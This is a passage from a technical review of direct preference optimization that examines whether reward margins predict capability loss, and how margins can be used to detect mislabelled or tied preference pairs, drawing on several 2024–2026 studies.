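Missing training data doesn't explain the pattern either. The preference pairs covered neither routing nor extraction, yet performance on extraction held up. The JSON task lost accuracy despite 171 relevant training pairs. Yuan suggests that the damage depends on format, since most of the pairs reward long analytical prose and routing requires a bare label, but three tasks are too few to test that idea.

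The next table tracks the average of the eight runs. The margins are running averages from the training log, so the last one differs slightly from 7.12. The JSON figures are averages of Yuan's results for each seed.

| Margin (β-scaled, per token) | Routing accuracy | Invalid routing labels | Valid but wrong labels | JSON accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | | | 98.8% |
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
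| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% | 93.9% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% | 89.1% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% | 93.0% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% | 95.2% |

Yuan describes a damage window between margins of 1 and 3, where routing accuracy fell by 23 points. But accuracy had already fallen 12 points by the time the margin reached 1. Some of that early loss may have come from starting at the full learning rate instead of raising it gradually. After the margin passed 3, it more than doubled while routing accuracy rose by about 5 points and JSON accuracy by 6. Stopping training at a margin of 3 would have produced close to the worst model for both tasks.

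Routing also kept getting worse in one way, despite its partial recovery. Around a margin of 3, the models began to invent labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. They later did this less often but chose the wrong valid label more and more often.

Under Yuan's exact-match scoring, extraction accuracy fell to 62% at the same point because the models had started writing "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". Accuracy was 99% when the scoring accepted both forms.

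At every checkpoint, nearly all of the margin came from the rejected responses. By the end of training, their average log-probability had fallen by 14.2 nats per token, while that of the chosen responses had risen by 0.05. This doesn't show that lowering the probability of the rejected responses caused the damage, because the supervised term and the part of the preference loss that raises the chosen responses changed the same weights, and Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised term.

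The results come from one small model and easily separated synthetic preferences. Training adjusted small added matrices, called adapters, in only 8 of the model's 32 layers. The results could differ with larger models, full fine-tuning or human-written preferences.

### The same adapter can have two different margins

The preference data contained 378 style pairs and 171 tool pairs. In the style pairs, the rejected response was a shortened version of an analytical answer, without its figures and dates. In the tool pairs, the rejected response differed from the chosen response only in calling the wrong tool. Yuan predicted that style pairs would have the larger held-out margins at every checkpoint.

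The prediction failed. The size of the error depended on whether Yuan measured the adapters on the compressed 4-bit model used in training or on the uncompressed 16-bit one. The table gives held-out margins, β-scaled and per token, averaged over the eight seeds. The 16-bit averages are calculated from the results for individual seeds.

| Checkpoint | Style, 4-bit | Tool, 4-bit | Style, 16-bit | Tool, 16-bit |
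|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training margin near 1 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Training margin near 3 | 2.62 | 3.43 | 1.88 | 2.85 |
| Training margin near 5 | 5.44 | 4.02 | 2.44 | 3.30 |
| End of training | 7.92 | 4.75 | 2.32 | 3.87 |

The margin for style pairs overtook the margin for tool pairs late in training on the 4-bit model, but never on the 16-bit model. Compression made the final held-out margin 3.4 times larger for style pairs but only 1.2 times larger for tool pairs, which reversed their order. Between the last two checkpoints, the style margin rose by almost half on the 4-bit model but fell slightly on the 16-bit one.

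Yuan could not identify the cause, because the rejected style responses are longer than the rejected tool responses and also differ in content. Neither the 4-bit nor the 16-bit margins are correct in general. Training optimized the 4-bit margins, and Yuan also ran the accuracy tests at four bits, so nobody knows whether routing accuracy would have fallen 30 points on the 16-bit model. Developers who train on a compressed model and deploy an uncompressed one need to repeat both the margin measurements and the accuracy tests on the uncompressed model.

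The log-likelihood of the correct test answers was more informative than the margin. Measured at 16 bits, it fell by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for JSON and 1.47 for routing, and the accuracy losses ranked the tasks in the same order. However, it predicted the size of those losses poorly. Log-likelihood fell 70% as much for JSON as for routing, but accuracy fell only about 12% as much.

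### Comparing finished runs

Across Yuan's eight seeds, final margins ranged from 6.2 to 8.0 and routing accuracy from 49% to 77%. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published results, is about +0.39. Runs with larger margins tended to be slightly more accurate, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance among eight runs.

Within a run, the correlation between margin and accuracy has the opposite sign, at about −0.84 across the six rows of the routing table. Both correlations can hold because training raised the margin and damaged routing in every run, but differences in margin between seeds after the same number of steps had little to do with how much routing was damaged in each. A practitioner who learned from one run that larger margins mean lower accuracy, and so chose the seed with the smallest margin, would have gained nothing, because that seed's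 accuracy was 62%, slightly below average.

Different training settings can make the final margin look more informative. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 161 pairs of actions. In each pair, the chosen action came from one of the model's successful attempts at a customer-service task and the rejected action from a failed attempt. Tang tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length, and published details of three.

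| Run | β | Steps | Mean chosen reward | Mean margin | Reward accuracy | Effect on customer-service tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.20 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
| Longer training | 0.20 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | banking score fell to 0.01 |
| Longer training, higher learning rate | 0.15 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

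Tang does not make clear whether the rewards and margins include β, but dividing them by β would not change the order of the runs. Across all 16 settings, Tang found that the sign of the chosen reward was the most useful signal. Runs improved when the chosen reward stayed positive but lost existing abilities when it turned negative, despite having larger margins. Reward accuracy was uninformative, since it was highest in the worst of the three runs.

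In the published runs, though, choosing the run with the smallest margin works just as well. The chosen reward's practical advantage is its natural threshold at zero, which the margin lacks. The evidence is also thin, because Tang used the same benchmark to build the preference pairs, pick the best run and report the final result, and the gain of 0.017 has no error bars.

A model can have a positive chosen reward and still lose other abilities. All eight of Yuan's final models had a slightly positive chosen reward when measured at four bits, yet their routing accuracy fell by 17 to 45 points. These results probably differ from Tang's because Tang's pairs came from the tasks on the test. The chosen reward measures whether training has kept the chosen responses in the pairs likely, so it is a poor guide to performance on a task the pairs don't cover.

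Margins can also miss a mismatch between training and deployment. Tang's first adapter was trained on prompts that lacked the planning instructions the deployed agent receives, and it lowered the average score from 0.349 to 0.296. Margins computed on those prompts would not have exposed the problem.

### A correlation that depends on units

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run trained a fresh copy of the base model for 200 steps. Pollanen then scored the models on 14 short probes, which compare the per-token log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. For Llama-2-7B, the final preference margin had a correlation of −0.91 with the average score on the logic probes.

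For Mistral-7B the same correlation was +0.27, so choosing the run with the largest margin would not always mean choosing the model with the worst logic. The logic score also combines only three probes, and Pollanen describes Llama's score as flat. A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far, so even −0.91 is compatible with a very small change in ability.

Pollanen also does not say whether the reported margins are multiplied by β, which affects the comparison across β. For Mistral, the reported margin is 1.4 at β = 0.0005 and 8.3 at β = 0.1. If those figures are multiplied by β, the unscaled margins are 2,800 and 83 nats, and the order is reversed. Dividing all 13 margins by β would change the correlation between Mistral's margins and its logic scores from +0.27 to about −0.6, so the sign depends on a scaling choice unrelated to what the model learned.

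Results on GSM8K, a larger test made up of grade-school mathematics problems, differ from the probe results on where ability declines. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was highest at β = 0.02. Pollanen interprets this as a loss of reasoning that the benchmark fails to detect, and calls the logic score at that setting strongly negative. However, the published score is −0.02, and scores ranged from −0.65 to +0.16. GSM8K has more than a thousand test problems, so it is stronger evidence about reasoning than three probes are.

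Pollanen also reports that a period of training at a high β leaves lasting damage. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of +0.29 over five seeds. Models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01 scored −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, which could explain the difference. A fair comparison would need 400 steps at 0.01. *Capability Traps in DPO*, which seems to describe a later version of the same work, reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting, instead of logic and formatting as in the earlier version.

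A sweep like this changes β deliberately, so it can show how β affects margins and test scores, but it cannot show that either outcome affects the other. The same applies to the negative correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate in *ECHO*, which mostly reflected differences between loss functions. Large differences in margin also do not always come with differences in performance. Xu and colleagues' label-smoothing sweep changed the margin almost fivefold but hardly affected held-out accuracy.

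### Similar margins from better and worse data

A more controlled approach keeps the model, prompts and loss fixed and changes only the responses. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each.

In the CLAIR dataset, the rejected response is Llama's own answer and the chosen one is GPT-4-turbo's light revision of it. The second dataset, Stronger Preferred, also uses Llama's answer as the rejected response, but GPT-4-turbo writes the chosen one from scratch. In the third, GPT-4-turbo judges which of two Llama answers is better. The fourth reuses UltraFeedback's existing judgements of answers from other models.

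On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, the reward curves for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred looked very similar, but the test results differed. The table shows the average change over 18 checkpoints on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Training data | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |
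| Judged answers from Llama | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Judged answers from other models | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

With DPO, the models trained on Stronger Preferred scored about 5 points lower than those trained on CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to how the two responses in each pair differ. CLAIR's light revisions mostly change things that make the answer better. Stronger Preferred uses a new answer from a different model, which also differs in style, length and structure, and the model being trained can widen the margin by learning any of these differences. Held-out pairs from the same dataset share them, so their margins grow too.

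The other two columns use losses that control the direction in which each response moves. With r_c and r_r for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, they are

APO-zero: −σ(r_c) + σ(r_r)

APO-down: σ(r_c) − σ(r_c − r_r)

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both likelihoods, but lowers the rejected response's more. On held-out pairs, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and like APO-down for the rest of training.

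Whether it helps to raise or lower the chosen reward depends on whether the chosen responses are better than what the model already writes. GPT-4-turbo's revisions usually are, and on CLAIR, APO-zero beat APO-down by 8 points. In the dataset of judged answers from other models, about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama, and APO-down did better. This limits Tang's rule about chosen rewards. A falling chosen reward is a bad sign when the chosen responses are the model's own successes, but it can be harmless or even useful when they are worse than its normal output.

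### Rejected responses that widen the margin without helping

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the rejected responses. They first trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o, then ran DPO on 24,248 new programming problems. For each problem, the chosen response was a correct program from GPT-4o, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test. The rejected program came from either a model the same size as the one being trained or a smaller one.

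Rejected programs from smaller models produced better students in all 18 combinations of model sizes. For the 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy on 5,000 new problems was 62.6% with rejected programs from a 3-billion-parameter model and 59.6% with those from the original 14-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues report that reward margins and likelihood curves did not reproduce this ordering.

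Their control experiments show how a margin can grow without the model improving. Some students learned from meaningless text of the same length as the rejected programs, and others learned from faulty programs written for different problems. A comparison group received no rejected responses, only further supervised training on the correct programs.

| Student size | Supervised training only | Meaningless text | Faulty programs for other problems | Faulty programs for the same problem |
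|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 57.4% | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| 14B | 60.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 62.6% |
| 32B | 64.5% | 64.5% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| 72B | 65.0% | 65.2% | 66.4% | 67.5% |

The implicit reward fell furthest for the meaningless text, but training against that text gave almost no improvement over supervised training, except for the smallest student. A model can easily make gibberish unlikely without learning anything about programming. Faulty programs were harder to make unlikely but more useful, even when they were written for a different problem.

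The likelihood of each source's rejected programs under the reference model, which Cai and colleagues calculated before DPO, predicted the results better. The more likely the programs were, the worse the trained student performed, with correlations between −0.75 and −0.97 at the four student sizes. Each correlation rests on only five to eight sources, so Cai and colleagues also tested the relationship directly. For each problem, they generated eight faulty programs from one source and selected a more likely or a less likely one. They kept only problems where the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had nearly equal lengths.

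Less likely programs gave better results for every source. With the 1.5B source, the 14B student reached 63.1% when it learned from the less likely programs and 61.9% when it learned from the more likely ones. Because the researchers controlled the selection, these results support a causal claim about which rejected responses to use, although the programs could still differ in ways the matching missed. The results don't support one about the margin, which is an outcome of training on those responses.

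### Limiting the margin directly

Testing whether large margins themselves do harm requires an experiment that changes the margin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *The Alignment Paradox*. On 22,267 factual questions, they found that five instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the corresponding base models. They define a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens have an average probability of at least 95%.

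That comparison covers all the training that turned a base model into an assistant, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO. It also used different prompt formats for the two models. When both models received the same plain prompts, the ratio was between 4 and 14 in the three pairs tested. The published counts are also inconsistent. The ratio for Qwen3-8B is 35 in one table and 10 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

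The researchers then trained Mistral-7B for ten passes over a preference dataset, once with standard DPO and once with a limit on the implicit reward margin m. The limited loss is

−log σ( min(m, M) ), where M = 3.8 · exp( −H / ln V )

Here H is the reference model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The limit M is β-scaled and is lower when the reference model is less certain. A pair stops contributing to training once its margin exceeds M.

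The margin in the published results is the gap between the model's two highest logits when it answers a factual question. Unlike the margin in the loss, it involves no preference pair or reference model.

| Passes over the data | DPO: logit gap | DPO: confident errors | DPO: accuracy | Limited: logit gap | Limited: confident errors | Limited: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 3.60 | 1,591 | 47.6% |
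| 3 | 3.92 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 3.71 | 1,612 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 4.12 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 3.74 | 1,610 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 4.38 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 3.78 | 1,559 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 4.51 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 3.77 | 1,480 | 47.6% |

With standard DPO, the logit gap and the number of confident errors rose together until the eighth pass. The errors then fell by 11% while the gap kept growing and accuracy kept falling, so even within one run, a larger gap did not always come with more confident errors. Training with the limit produced 35% fewer confident errors after eight passes, and accuracy did not decline. After one pass, which is closer to how long developers usually run DPO, the difference was only 2%.

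The limit also reduced confident errors in a Llama 3.1 model from 132 to 94. For Qwen3-8B, the logit gap did not grow under standard DPO, and the limit made almost no difference. The Qwen result fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that unchecked margin growth causes the errors, though it comes from only one model.

The two Mistral runs differed by design in their loss, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that the limit prevented the decline. It is less clear whether the limit worked by keeping margins small, because it also stops training on every pair that reaches it. This acts like early stopping for each pair, and fewer effective updates could have preserved accuracy whatever the size of the margins. Yuan planned a similar experiment but dropped it because holding the margin down would also have changed the total training pressure and the distance from the reference model.

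A better test would compare limited and unlimited runs that had moved equally far from the reference model but had different margins. If the runs with larger margins still made more confident errors, the margin itself would be a more plausible cause. The test would need several seeds, because Yuan's eight models had identical settings but differed by up to 28 points in final accuracy on routing.

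## Experiments with planted label errors and tied pairs

Margins may be more useful for finding faults in the data than for judging the finished model. If a pair's margin stays negative while most others grow, its label could be wrong. To test this, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so most plant errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs.

### Why a wrong label is easiest to see early

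As the theory section suggested, a model may learn what the pairs have in common before it memorizes wrong labels. For example, take one pair and 100 others that reward similar qualities. Suppose a unit of gradient weight on the pair itself raises its margin by 1, and a unit on any of the others raises it by 0.05. Every gradient weight starts at 0.5, so the pair's margin initially grows at 0.5 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 3. If someone swaps the pair's label, the other pairs push its margin down instead, and the rate becomes 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.

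Later, the other pairs might have margins of 3 and the swapped pair a margin of −2. The others' gradient weights have dropped to 0.047 each, while the swapped pair's has risen to 0.88. Its margin now grows at a rate of 0.88 − 0.24 = 0.64, and with enough passes over the data it becomes positive, which means the model has memorized the wrong label.

A wrong label doesn't always produce a negative margin. If a pair has only five others like it, its margin grows at a rate of 0.625 with the right label and 0.375 with the wrong one, so the error only slows the growth. A correctly labeled pair that goes against the general pattern would behave the same way.

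In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) trained a reward function on experts' choices between crystals. The function memorized its training comparisons, fitting them almost perfectly, so estimating the share of wrong labels from those comparisons gave too low a figure. The researchers therefore trained on four fifths of the comparisons, measured margins on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every comparison had a held-out margin. The same approach would work for DPO, but it would require five training runs.

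### Averaging over epochs

A cheaper option is to record each pair's margin throughout a single run. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed this idea for classifiers, three years before DPO. After each of E epochs, they recorded the probability p that the model gave to an example's label. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation over epochs:

mean = (1/E) Σ pₑ

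variability = √( (1/E) Σ (pₑ − mean)² )

For DPO, the equivalent probability is the confidence σ(m). Suppose one pair has margins of 1, 2 and 3 after three epochs, and another has −1, 1 and 3. Both end at the same margin, but the first pair has a mean confidence of 0.85 and a variability of 0.09, compared with 0.65 and 0.28 for the second. The second pair's lower mean partly reflects the model's early disagreement with the label, which the final margin doesn't show.

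Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the method on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 questions about what a sentence refers to. They flipped the labels of 1% of the examples, choosing ones the model had found easy. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower mean probabilities. In a balanced test, a simple classifier separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly when it used only the mean, but reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 70% when it used only variability.

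The classifier's perfect score on planted errors did not carry over to errors already in the datasets. When the researchers applied it to the original labels, it flagged only 31 WinoGrande examples. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, but also 13% of the unflagged ones, which would amount to about 5,000 examples across the dataset. The classifier had therefore missed nearly all of the problem examples. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it flagged 15,000 of 500,000 examples, and 76% of the flagged examples and 4% of the unflagged ones were judged mislabelled or ambiguous. By the same calculation, it found a little over a third of the problem examples in SNLI.

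### Ties that average to zero

Some pairs have no right label because the two responses are equally good, so the best margin for these ties is zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether a model trained with DPO only on clear preferences gives ties small margins.

A seven-billion-parameter translation model, BLOOMZ-mt-7b, produced 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence in a test set, and an automatic metric scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations of each sentence formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled as chosen. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. The table shows margins on held-out pairs built the same way from another test set. The margins are summed over the response and scaled by β = 0.1.

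| Training | Clear pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Tied pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Ties recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 33% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 62% |
| Tie-aware loss on both | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 72% |

After training on clear pairs, the margins for ties had a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13.2 corresponds to a confidence above 99.999%. The model had preferences this extreme in both directions, and they cancelled in the mean, so someone who saw only the mean on a training dashboard would think the model was nearly indifferent between the two translations. The standard deviation was still 9.4 at β = 0.5 and 7.9 at β = 1.

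The last column uses a rule that classifies a pair as tied when a tie is the most likely outcome. With the paper's settings, this means a margin between −0.85 and 0.85. A third of the tied pairs fell inside that range even after training on clear pairs alone. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 13.2 would put only about 5% there, so the distribution must have had a narrow peak and very long tails. A histogram would show this shape, which can't be seen from the mean and standard deviation.

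Including ties in training made the margins less extreme for both clear and tied pairs. The noise formula from the theory section helps explain why. Labels on ties are close to coin flips, and ties made up half of the training data. If the model couldn't distinguish tied pairs from clear ones, the effect would be like flipping 25% of all labels, which gives an optimal margin of 1.1. The observed mean of 2.4 for clear pairs suggests that the model distinguished them only partly. The model also stayed closer to the reference, but its translations got worse, so the narrower distribution of margins did not indicate a better model.

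The tie-aware loss avoids this trade-off by giving ties their own objective. It draws on a 1967 model by the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, in which judges declare a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. For a clear pair the loss is −log σ(m − α), and for a tie it is, apart from a constant,

−log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α)

where α = ln 3. The tie loss is lowest at m = 0. With this loss, ties no longer harmed translation quality, and the standard deviation of their margins fell to 1.3. The method needs someone to mark the ties first, however. For a summarization dataset without such marks, Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. Removing those pairs and retraining improved the summaries.

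### Correcting every label by the same amount

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023, and Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) in 2024. Both of these early remedies for wrong labels assume that a known share ε of the labels has been flipped at random, without trying to identify which ones.

Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss. cDPO applies label smoothing, the technique that TPO-S uses, to the DPO loss:

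L_cDPO(m) = (1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

As with annotator agreement, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence is 1 − ε. With ε = 20%, every pair gets a target margin of ln 4, or about 1.4.

rDPO instead looks for a loss L whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels:

(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = ℓ(m)

The same equation must hold with m and −m exchanged. Solving the two together gives

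L_rDPO(m) = [ (1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

cDPO pulls a large margin back toward the target, while rDPO keeps pushing it up. At ε = 20%, rDPO's push never drops below a third of DPO's maximum, whereas DPO's own push fades to zero as the margin grows. rDPO works if the model learns what the pairs have in common, because the flipped labels then push the other way and the average matches training on clean labels. If the model can memorize each label separately, these pushes don't cancel, and rDPO's margins grow even faster than DPO's.

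cDPO has a different problem. Even without smoothing, random flips give DPO a finite optimal margin, which is also 1.4 at 20% noise when the true preferences are one-sided. Smoothing lowers this further. The optimal confidence becomes (1 − ε)² + ε² = 68%, a margin of only 0.75. cDPO in effect corrects for the same noise twice, which may be why it did worse than plain DPO in the comparison below.

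### Estimating which labels are wrong

Newer methods use each pair's margin to decide how far to trust its label. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, sort pairs into three states: clean, flipped and tied. They first standardize the margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result, z, gives each state a score:

clean: ln π_c + z/τ

flipped: ln π_f − z/τ

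tied: ln π_t − |z|/τ_t

The three π values are starting weights, and τ and τ_t control how sharply the scores respond to the margin. A softmax turns the scores into weights q that add up to one, and the corrected loss is

q_c ℓ(m) + q_f ℓ(−m) + q_t ln(1 + e^|m|)

The last term is smallest when the margin is zero. The first 7% of training uses plain DPO because early margins carry little information. The corrected loss then gradually replaces the DPO loss, most strongly for pairs whose state is clear.

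Subtracting the mean can make the method train partly against labels that are probably correct according to the model. If the average margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a pair with a margin of 1 has a z of −1.33. With equal starting weights and τ = 1, its flipped weight would be 14 times its clean weight, although the model gives the label a 73% probability of being correct. This could help explain why the average flipped weight was 0.27 in a test where only 5% of the labels were planted errors. The average rose to 0.47 when 30% were planted errors.

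The weights do carry some information about individual pairs. With 20% of labels flipped, the average flipped weight was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. The AUROC was 0.73, so a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tied weight was worse than the flipped weight at identifying planted ties, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.66.

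*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* trusts labels unless there is strong evidence against them. Its method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at 0.5 the pair has no influence, and at 0 the label is reversed. Giving every pair its own weight would let the method discount or reverse any label, so it adds a penalty for departing from 1. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the weights. When updating the weights, the method divides margins by a robust measure of their spread but doesn't subtract the mean, so a negative value still means disagreement with the label. In the language model experiments, a pair lost weight on the first update only if its margin was more than 0.85 units below zero. A pair two units below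 zero would get a weight of about 0.66.

The same paper compares the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels flipped at random. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, as judged by a reward model and averaged over three seeds. cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
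|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both methods that use individual margins maintained their performance as label errors increased, but this doesn't prove that they found the errors. The share of PLC-DPO's corrections that fell on flipped pairs equaled the flip rate, as it would if the method had chosen pairs at random. For RW-DPO, the share was 26% at a flip rate of 10% and 51% at 30%.

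This conflicts with the results of Cho and colleagues, whose average weights at 20% flips imply that about 37% of the total flipped weight fell on flipped pairs. They accumulated the weights during training, while the later study recalculated them from the final model after two epochs. Memorization could have erased the difference between flipped and unflipped pairs by then, though the studies may also have differed in model and settings. Either way, PLC-DPO's strong win rates with evenly spread corrections suggest that some of its benefit comes from restraining margins in general. It also beat DPO with no planted flips.

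RW-DPO's flags were more precise after two epochs of training than after one. The share that were correct rose from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate. The threshold for how much disagreement triggers a flag also changed between these runs, so training time may not explain the whole improvement. A model needs some training before its disagreement with a label means much, and the best time to measure margins is probably after it has learned the general pattern but before it has memorized the exceptions.

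### Learning the weights

The third approach trains a small network to set the weights. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, the network receives each pair's margin, m, and the sum of its two implicit rewards. It outputs two numbers, a and b, and the method multiplies the pair's loss by σ(am + b). This method can ignore a label but, unlike PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, cannot reverse it.

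The network needs a training signal that doesn't depend on the labels. The researchers translated prompts into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but should not change which response is better. At each step, they made a trial update to the language model with the current weights. They checked whether the updated model preferred the same response under the original and the retranslated prompt, using only pairs where it was at least 60% confident. They adjusted the network's parameters to improve this consistency, then made the real update to the language model with the new weights.

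The researchers trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF. The table shows the average weights by the end.

| Labels flipped | Summaries: unflipped | Summaries: flipped | HH-RLHF: unflipped | HH-RLHF: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network distinguished flipped pairs best in the summary data with the fewest errors, and it could hardly distinguish them in HH-RLHF with the most errors. An AI judge preferred the resulting models to those trained with DPO in all six settings, including HH-RLHF with the most errors.

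A much simpler version, with σ(m) as the weight and no network, scored slightly higher in two of the six. This weight counteracts the usual gradient weight. At a margin of −2, DPO gives a pair a gradient weight of 0.88, and multiplying by σ(−2) = 0.12 reduces it to about 0.10. Pairs that the model disagrees with then have little effect on it, which slows memorization, but correct, difficult pairs lose influence too.

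### How many flags are right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If 10% of 10,000 pairs are flipped, a detector that flags 80% of flipped pairs and 10% of clean ones will flag 800 of the 1,000 errors and 900 of the 9,000 clean pairs. Only 800 of the 1,700 flags, or 47%, are correct.

| Labels flipped | Errors flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Flags that are right |
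|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |

With 10% of labels wrong, reversing every flagged label would fix 800 errors but create 900 new ones, leaving the dataset with 100 more errors than before. Deleting the flagged pairs instead would leave 8,300 pairs, of which 200, or 2.4%, have wrong labels. But it would also remove 900 correctly labeled pairs, which may include some of the most informative ones.

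The detector in this example is better than the ones researchers have built for language models. RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of flipped pairs and 11–13% of clean ones. At a flip rate of 10%, deleting the flagged pairs would remove about 1,300 of 10,000 pairs but lower the error rate only from 10% to about 8%. When flags are this unreliable, reducing the weight of suspect pairs, as RW-DPO does, is a reasonable compromise.

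The same method did far better in a simulation where a simple linear model was correct by design and only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels. It flagged 95% of the errors and 0.8% of the clean pairs. The poor results on language models therefore seem to come mainly from noise in the models' margins.

### False alarms from an approximate margin

A method can include the base rate in its calculation. If a share ε of labels is flipped and the model would otherwise give the recorded label a probability p = σ(m), then Bayes' rule gives

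P(flipped) = ε(1 − p) / [ (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) ]

The probability that a pair's label is wrong exceeds 50% only when its margin m is below −ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This threshold is −2.9 if 5% of labels are wrong and −2.2 if 10% are, so a slightly negative margin doesn't make a label more likely to be wrong than right.

The formula assumes that margins are accurate log-odds. In the noisy runs from the theory section, DPO's margins were about four times the predicted size. If every margin is inflated fourfold, a pair whose accurate margin is −0.75 gets a margin of −3 and is flagged, even though its label has only a 10% chance of being wrong at a 5% error rate.

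Okabe and colleagues used this formula in their crystal study and showed how much the choice of margin matters. Their diffusion model generates a crystal by removing noise over 1,000 steps. Computing the probability of a finished crystal is infeasible, so the usual adaptation of DPO to diffusion models uses a surrogate margin based on how well the model removes noise at one random step. Okabe and colleagues instead kept the generator frozen and learned a separate reward function r. They defined the preferred distribution as the generator's probabilities multiplied by e^r and rescaled to sum to one, which makes the margin between two crystals exactly the difference between their rewards. They also estimated a scaling factor on held-out comparisons to convert the margins into log-odds.

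To test both margins, they took 2,714 comparisons labelled by a numerical score and flipped a known share at random.

| Labels flipped | Estimate from exact margins | Estimate from surrogate margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

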